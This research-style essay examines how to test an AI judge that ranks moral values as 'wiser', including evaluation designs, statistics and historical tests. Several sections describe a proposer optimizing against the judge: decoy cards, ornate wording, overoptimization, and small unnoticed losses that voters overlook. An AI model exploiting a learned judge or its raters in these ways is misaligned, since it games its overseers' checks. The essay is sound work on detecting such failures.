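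"Igniting Curiosity" could split in the same way. A teacher can usually fascinate a child only by finding something that suits the child, so votes about teachers don't show whether people value any fascination or only fascination that is the child's own. If an AI system could make any child fascinated by anything, voters who had agreed on the card might disagree about what they had meant by it, and some might find that they had never meant anything precise enough to decide between the two. Their past votes then wouldn't establish which value is wiser. Even a perfect prediction of their next votes wouldn't, because those votes might depend on the wording of the question.

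Alexander thinks this is a problem only for people who, like him, believe that morality depends on our conception of it. If moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, they determine the right answer even in extreme cases. But those facts wouldn't help the judge find that answer, because the judge learns from votes, and the votes fit several meanings equally well.

The meanings of "wise" may also diverge in ordinary situations. *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that positive emotion and meaning conflict in ordinary lives as well as extreme ones, because the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle. If the meanings of "wise" do too, developers can collect votes on ordinary situations and teach a judge which meaning people prefer. Those votes would not cover conflicts that arise only once a system can do something new, such as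 creating a passion on demand.

One commenter on Alexander's essay suggests a cautious rule for such cases, which is to take all the standards that roughly agree on ordinary situations and choose the option whose lowest rating by any of them is highest. A wiser-than judge that followed this rule would avoid values that are wonderful by one meaning of "wise" and terrible by another. But if the meanings rank values in opposite orders, few new values will pass, and the judge will mostly recommend what people already do.

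Another option is to define the wiser value as the one people would choose if they were wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues discuss the best-known version, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which tells an AI system to do what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. This allows for the mistakes of actual raters, but it gives an answer only where the improved people would agree, and Alexander's argument is a reason to doubt that they would. Developers also can't collect votes from these hypothetical people, and Klingefjord and colleagues say it is unclear how a system should work out what they would want. This is one reason Klingefjord and colleagues prefer a written record of values that people can inspect.

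### When people's own judgment fails

People's moral judgment also comes from limited experience, so it may fail in new situations much as a learned judge does. The LessWrong topic page *Human-AI Safety* collects posts on such problems, including two that Wei Dai wrote in December 2018. Most people know what they think of a teacher who reads a pupil's diary, but fewer have a settled view on whether a system that millions of people confide in should use one person's secrets to give better advice to another. People asked about such a system will probably still answer, but their answer may depend on which example they hear first.

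A search for values that people approve of can find weak points in people's judgment as well as in the judge. The proposer also has an advantage over the people who check its work, because it is easy to measure whether an argument persuaded someone, so a system can practice persuasion with quick feedback. There is no equally simple way to measure whether someone can tell bad persuasion from a good argument, which they must do to resist it.

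As a safeguard, people can compare their immediate reaction with what they conclude on reflection. A voter who finds a story moving can ask what would happen if everyone lived by the new value, and a voter who has a clever argument for something cruel may hesitate because it feels wrong. But this helps only when reaction and reflection disagree, and a good enough story could influence both, for instance by making a value attractive and supplying the reasons for it.

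### Taylor's case for gains without a final standard

These objections assume that a verdict can be right or wrong only by some standard of wisdom. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1989) argues that people can show that moving from one moral view to another is a gain without first agreeing on outside criteria. They claim only that view Y is better than view X, whatever turns out to be true in the end, and a later view Z may replace Y. On this account, a moral graph only needs to get the next comparison right, without settling what "wise" means in every extreme case.

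Taylor gives the example of Pete, who screams at his parents, is arrogant toward his younger siblings and constantly feels cheated. Pete eventually realizes that he had vaguely assumed the eldest child is owed more. Once he sees the assumption clearly, he rejects it. He is confident that his new view is better because he reached it by clearing up a confusion.

Taylor finds a similar pattern in science. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon. Theories of inertia explained both the cannonball's flight and why the earlier thinkers had been stuck. One can convincingly describe the change from Aristotle to Galileo as a gain in understanding, but not the reverse change.

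Requiring this asymmetry is stricter than requiring a convincing story in one direction, which is what the trial's voters read. If a writer can make the move from curiosity to discipline look as wise as the reverse, Taylor's reasoning gives no grounds for calling either move a gain.

Taylor's account fits untested proposals from a superhuman system less well. Pete's confidence is justified only if he really was confused. Someone could instead persuade him that his anger was a healthy demand for respect, and he might feel that this had cleared things up just as well. Taylor also concedes that a debate between the old science and the new would have been a stand-off before either side had any results. The new science's success settled it. A voter who reads a story about a value nobody has lived by is likewise judging before there are any results.

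Other beliefs can also keep people from recognizing wiser values. Taylor discusses the torture and execution of a man in mid-18th-century France for parricide, a crime that then included attacking the king. In his view, people at the time thought pain mattered, but they also believed that a terrible crime disturbed the order of the world and that a terrible punishment helped to restore it. As that belief declined, it became rational to care more about reducing suffering. People who still held it might well have voted against a card about humane punishment, however good the story. An AI system proposing wiser values to us might also have to correct our beliefs about the world, and we would have to check those corrections too.

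Taylor allows that some disputes, especially between very different cultures, may be impossible to settle by reason, though he thinks people should try before assuming so.

### Where a series of approved steps can lead

Taylor's view supports step-by-step checking, in which an AI system proposes only small changes that people can understand. But people who approve every step may not approve of the final value. Even when nobody's views change, a chain of majority votes can end at a value that every voter ranks below the starting value. A series can also go wrong when the same person approves every step, as in this invented example that starts from curiosity.

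| What the value has a system attend to | Why it might seem wiser than the value before |
|---|---|
| Signs of a child's genuine interest | Starting point |
| Interests the child hasn't noticed yet | Finds passions the child would have missed |
| Ways to put promising interests in the child's path | Leaves less to luck |
| Interests likely to end in disappointment, and ways to steer around them | Spares the child needless failure |
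| The interests that would make the child happiest, and ways to create them | Serves the child's happiness more reliably |

The first value in the series is to follow a child's curiosity, and the last is to manufacture it. A parent could approve every step and still be appalled by the last value. Every story in the series can be true, because each value improves on the one before it in the way described. But each step also takes away a little of the child's independence, and four losses that each seem worth accepting may be unacceptable in total. Yet a Bradley-Terry judge would assign a higher probability to the last value being wiser than the first than to any single step being an improvement.

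Occasional random mistakes are less dangerous than mistakes that all go in the same direction. If 19 of 20 steps each gain one unit of wisdom and the other loses five, the series still gains 14 units. But suppose voters overlook any loss smaller than one unit, and every step loses half a unit of independence. After 20 steps, ten units are gone and nobody has noticed. A proposer trained to win approval is likely to produce this pattern, because it learns which losses voters overlook.

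Developers could also ask people to compare the last value directly with the first. This would probably expose the problem with the curiosity series, but a rejection wouldn't always mean that a step was wrong. Many spectators at an 18th-century execution might have rejected today's views on punishment, though most of us would say they are wiser. People who have gone through all the steps may approve of the result because they learned something or because the steps changed what they care about, and their votes would look the same either way.

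Voters can judge small steps between values more easily than large ones, but small steps make the total change harder to see. Comparing the first and last values directly shows that change, but voters may not understand the last value without the steps in between. Where the two kinds of vote conflict, a developer could leave the pair unranked and stop extending that part of the graph until people have lived with the intermediate values for a while.

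A moral graph at least makes it possible to undo a mistake, because people can trace a winning value to the votes behind it. Later voters could find and remove the step that went wrong, unless the steps after it have changed what they would regard as a mistake.

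## How could the judge's unrated verdicts be tested?

In its 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute suggested that developers could test whether models predict parts of the moral graph they haven't seen as well as people do. A model that passed might earn a rating of "human moral equivalence", which regulators could require in fields such as medicine. Nobody appears to have run such a test on a wiser-than judge. A research group could do it with existing methods, but it would need far more votes than the trial collected and kinds of evidence the judge never trained on.

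### Holding out more than random edges

The simplest test is to hide some edges at random, train the judge on the rest, and check its verdicts on the hidden edges. This covers only the easiest unrated comparisons, because most cards in the hidden edges also appear in the training edges. Biologists who predict which proteins interact have the same problem. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* uses a scheme by Park and Marcotte that reports separate results for test pairs in which both proteins, one protein or neither appeared in training. A test of the judge could separate card pairs in the same way, and also hold out contexts and groups of voters.

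| What researchers hold out | What a good score would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | The judge can fill gaps between rated cards | How it handles new cards and contexts |
| All votes in some contexts | It can adjust its verdicts to a new situation | Situations unlike any in the graph |
| All votes on some cards | It can assess an unfamiliar value | Cards that a system wrote to score highly |
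| All votes from some groups of people | Its verdicts carry over to other voters | Who is right when the groups disagree |

Each test needs a simple rule for the judge to beat. *DTI-Voodoo*, a study that predicts which drugs act on which proteins, warns that when pairs are split at random, a naive classifier can score well using only the number of partners each drug or protein has. For values cards, the equivalent rule would pick whichever card won a larger share of its votes in training. A judge that can't beat this rule has learned which cards are popular but little about how they compare. In a new context, the judge should also beat a rule that repeats the verdict from the old context.

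Holding out 17 of the trial's 85 cards at random would leave only about 64 of the 100 edges for training, on average. Another 32 would have one held-out card, and just four would have two. The result would also depend heavily on which 17 cards were chosen, so researchers should repeat the split with different cards. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* ran each of its splits ten times with different partitions.

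To test the judge across groups, researchers could train it on Republicans' votes and test it on Democrats', since the trial recorded political affiliation. They could also collect votes in other countries, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates, where Klingefjord and colleagues say their process might work less well.

If the test votes depend on the same kind of story that GPT-4 wrote, none of these splits would reveal the stories' influence. Researchers could show some voters a story about moving from discipline to curiosity, others an equally good story about the reverse, and a third group only the cards. If most voters approve of both stories, the pair has no reliable direction and shouldn't count for or against the judge.

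### How many comparisons a test needs

A judge's measured accuracy p on n independent comparisons has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a judge scores 75% on 100 edges, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points either way, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 67% to 83%. Even this precision would require testing on every edge in the published graph, leaving none for training.

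Finding out whether accuracy falls between two conditions, such as familiar and new cards, takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

comparisons in each condition. A fall from 75% to 65% takes about 330 per condition, or more than three times the whole published graph. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this kind of calculation. It also corrects for testing many conditions at once, which matters here because 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

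A paired design needs fewer comparisons. Researchers would train two judges on equally many votes, include the test cards in only one judge's training data, and give both judges the same test pairs. Suppose the judge trained on the test cards is the only one right on 15% of pairs, and the other judge is the only one right on 5%. About 155 pairs would be enough to detect this ten-point difference in accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons for language models generally.

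These figures assume independent comparisons, but a judge that misreads one card will probably get several of that card's pairs wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of their paraphrases. Researchers could likewise resample whole cards or contexts here. The paper also cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that were true here, the correct margin would be 14 to 21 points instead of 8.5.

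The correct answers are uncertain too. If 60% of all potential voters favor one card, most voters in a sample of 15 will favor the other card 21% of the time, so even a perfect judge would score only 79% on such pairs. A single condition with 15 votes on each of 330 pairs would need 4,950 votes, or 1,650 people casting three votes each. The paired design would need 775 people.

### Whether people would give the same answer again

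People's own answers can also change. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants came back for up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices reappeared each time with the details in a different order. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in cases where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% of the time in three controversial cases. Just five people never changed an answer.

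Carelessness probably doesn't explain why people's answers varied. The software asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. In the controversial cases, they also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. Their answers varied most when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

Someone who gives their usual answer 87% of the time will agree with their own earlier answer only about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²). A judge that knew such voters' usual answers would still get 13% of their individual votes wrong. Researchers should therefore ask some voters the same questions again a week later, so they can compare the judge's accuracy with how often people agree with themselves. Majorities may be steadier than individuals, but Boerstler and colleagues measured only individuals, and they asked people to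 choose between patients, which is a different task from saying whether someone became wiser.

A changed answer can reflect a change of view as well as noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people and found that they changed 6% to 20% of their answers, depending on the case. Some people came to rely more on the factor they considered most important, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither. For wisdom votes, researchers could at least ask people who changed their votes whether they had noticed something new.

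Models trained on people whose answers were least stable had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than models trained on people whose answers were most stable. For the least stable group, errors also tended to grow with time since training. A wiser-than judge might likewise need fresh votes as people's answers change, even if nobody optimized against it.

### Reworded cards and empty ones

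Accuracy tests use the cards' existing wording, so researchers should also test the judge on cards they have deliberately reworded. *reWordBench* (2025) did this for reward models, using changes that preserve an answer's meaning or at least preserve which answer is better. Even minor changes greatly reduced the accuracy of leading models, sometimes to well below chance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the benchmark's 28 kinds of change, which include paraphrasing by a language model and converting text to speech and back.

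For values cards, researchers could paraphrase the text, shuffle the list of things to attend to, and swap which card comes first. A judge that gives each card its own score will always pass the swap test, but one that reads both cards together may favor the first.

A judge can also pass if its verdicts depend little on the cards' content. Zhou and Li found that stable verdicts need not be accurate, so the test should include some edits that ought to change the verdict. For example, if "signs of genuine interest" on the curiosity card becomes "signs of obedience", people will probably stop calling that card wiser than the discipline card, and the judge's verdict should change too.

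Researchers could separate style from substance by writing a plain and an ornate version of each card in a pair. Voters consider card A wiser than card B, and the table shows invented figures for how much higher the judge scores card A.

| | B in plain words | B in ornate words |
|---|---|---|
| A in plain words | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| A in ornate words | 2.2 | 1.0 |

This judge adds 1.2 points for ornate wording, which is more than the difference between the values. Its verdict is therefore wrong when only the less wise card is ornate, but it would pass a test in which both cards had the same style. People should vote on all four versions too, because they can also mistake impressive language for depth. If their votes shift less than the judge's predictions when the style changes, the difference is the judge's own error.

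Decoys are cards that imitate the style of wise ones without saying what to attend to, such as "Moments when presence deepens into presence". The judge should rank them below almost any card from a participant. Even if none of 300 decoys beats an ordinary card, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a system that tried 100 decoys would have a 63% chance of finding one that succeeds.

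Developers can also use these tests for training. In *reWordBench*, training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved its loss of accuracy on one difficult set of questions and helped with other kinds of change. Developers should keep some kinds of change out of training, or the test will only measure how well the judge handles changes it was trained on. Researchers can only write decoys for weaknesses they think of, and optimization can expose others.

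### A best-of-n sweep with human raters

Aouad and colleagues measured how quality changes with the number of candidates, but they used a large reward model instead of people and left human preferences to future work. A small version with people would be affordable. For each of 100 contexts, a language model writes 256 cards, and the judge picks the best of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. People who didn't take part in the original votes then compare each winner with an ordinary card for the same context. They see no story and don't know which card the judge picked.

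The results belong on a plot of the winner's share of votes against KL divergence. One line shows the share the judge predicts, and another shows the actual share. The table gives invented results for a judge whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| Candidates | KL, in nats | Judge's prediction | People's votes, if the cards really improve | People's votes, if the judge is overoptimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
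| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 74% | 63% | 62% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 85% | 71% | 68% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 91% | 76% | 62% |
| 256 | 4.5 | 94% | 80% | 48% |

If the cards really improve, people's line keeps rising, but more slowly than the judge's. In this case, half of each gain in score is real. With overoptimization, people's line peaks and then falls while the judge's keeps rising. By 256 candidates, people would slightly prefer the ordinary card.

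Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes about 350 independent votes at each point on the plot. Votes on the same card tend to agree, so with ten votes per card and a correlation of 0.2 between those votes, researchers would need 2.8 times as many, or about 1,000 votes on 100 winning cards. Five points would take 5,000 votes, or nearly 1,700 people at three votes each.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an earlier method whose controls would be useful here. One control compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. Best-of-1 is the equivalent in the sweep because both cards are ordinary. Another control includes a known difference. For example, researchers could remove the useful items from some cards and check that raters notice. Raters who miss this damage would probably miss overoptimization too.

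Researchers should also decide beforehand how large a fall would matter, because a small study can easily miss one. It would be worth having a language model that wasn't trained on the wisdom votes pick winners from the same cards. If people liked its choices just as much, the judge would have learned little from the votes.

A fall in people's votes would be more informative than a rise, since Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that approval can rise when quality doesn't. The sweep stops at 4.5 nats, so a good result wouldn't show that the judge could withstand reinforcement learning.

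### People with experience, and people who try the value

New raters can still share the original voters' blind spots. For the context "when advising someone in distress", researchers could ask hospice nurses and crisis-line volunteers to vote on the same pairs as lay raters. The pairs on which the two groups disagree are the useful ones. If the groups disagree on 15% of 1,000 pairs, researchers could use those 150 to estimate how often the judge's verdict matches the experienced group's, to within about eight percentage points.

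If a judge trained only on lay votes usually agreed with more experienced people, that would suggest it had learned something besides its raters' mistakes. But experience is an imperfect guide to wisdom. Crisis-line volunteers may prefer a value because they learned it in training, and experienced people disagree with one another.

Researchers could also test almost directly whether one value makes another unnecessary, as the moral graph's definition of "wiser" requires. They could randomly assign parents to spend a month attending to the items on either the curiosity card or the discipline card, then ask whether they had needed the other one. The edge would gain support if few parents in the curiosity group said they had needed the discipline card but many in the discipline group said they had needed the curiosity card. Researchers should record the judge's predictions before the month begins.

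Dropout would be a serious problem. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 completed all five sessions, although the sessions took two weeks at most. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 3,100 parents to end up with 330. Parents who find a value useless are also more likely to quit, which would make the value look better than it is unless researchers follow up with them. A month is also a short time for judging how to raise a child. The method can't test values meant only for an AI system, because no person can live by them.

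### Training on older views and testing on later ones

Researchers could test a judge on moral changes that have already happened, by training it on the views of one period and checking whether it anticipates those of the next. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides tools for experiments of this kind. It includes versions of Llama 3 trained on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of the time. In one task, a model receives preferences century by century and is scored on how close its answers to moral questions come to those of later centuries.

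When Qiu and colleagues trained with a reward model, methods that continued past trends scored up to 29.5, compared with 23.3 for methods that just followed each century's preferences. With direct preference optimization, the methods that just followed preferences did slightly better (31.7 against 31.3). Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and say their historical models have limited ability to reflect the values of their periods.

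Another difficulty is that Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any from the 18th century, so a judge built on it could "predict" the abolition of slavery from memory. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) report in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to ignore later events doesn't reliably solve this. They used Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on English text published before 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a smaller model with an earlier cutoff. It assigns lower probability to events after 1913 than to earlier ones, as it should, while a modern Llama model shows little change.

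Such a model would be a cleaner starting point for a judge, but there are no votes on values cards from 1913. Researchers would have to construct comparisons from advice columns or parliamentary debates, which overrepresent people whose words were printed.

Researchers would also need to score changed and unchanged views separately. Suppose a test has 200 comparisons, and majority opinion has since reversed on 40 of them. A judge that repeats the views of 1913 gets 160 right, or 80%. A judge that predicts half the reversals but gets a tenth of the other comparisons wrong scores 82%. The overall scores hardly differ, although the first judge predicted none of the reversals. Getting half the reversals right could also be luck. With 40 reversals, a judge would need to get about two thirds right before researchers could rule out guessing.

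The most serious objection is that later views may not be wiser. In the early 20th century, many educated people in Britain and the United States came to support eugenics. A judge trained on the views of the 1870s and tested on those of the 1920s could have gained points for endorsing it. Qiu and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about which direction counts as progress, so a high score in their task shows only that a model was close to later opinion.

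Asking people today which changes were improvements doesn't fully solve the problem, because they judge the past by present values. Their picture of the past may also be wrong. Yakura and colleagues cite research showing that people believe others used to be kinder and more honest, although surveys over time show little change. In their experiment with 240 people, using Talkie reduced this belief more than using GPT-5.5 did.

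Researchers could limit the test to changes in view that are justified by something other than having come later. Taylor's account suggests choosing cases where the old view depended on a belief that people later found to be false, such as the belief that a terrible punishment repairs the order of the world. This would exclude changes in fashion, but researchers would then have to use their own moral judgment to decide which answers are correct.

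### Values beyond all raters

None of these tests gives direct evidence about values that no rater can judge, because every test needs someone who can say which value is wiser. The historical test comes closest, with people in 1913 standing in for today's voters and today's voters standing in for people who know better. If a judge repeatedly anticipated changes that its raters would have rejected but later people had good reasons to accept, it would be more plausible that the judge could do so again.

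A judge could also pass every test just by predicting what people will say, because votes from experienced people, reports from parents who tried a value, and the opinions of later generations are all human verdicts.
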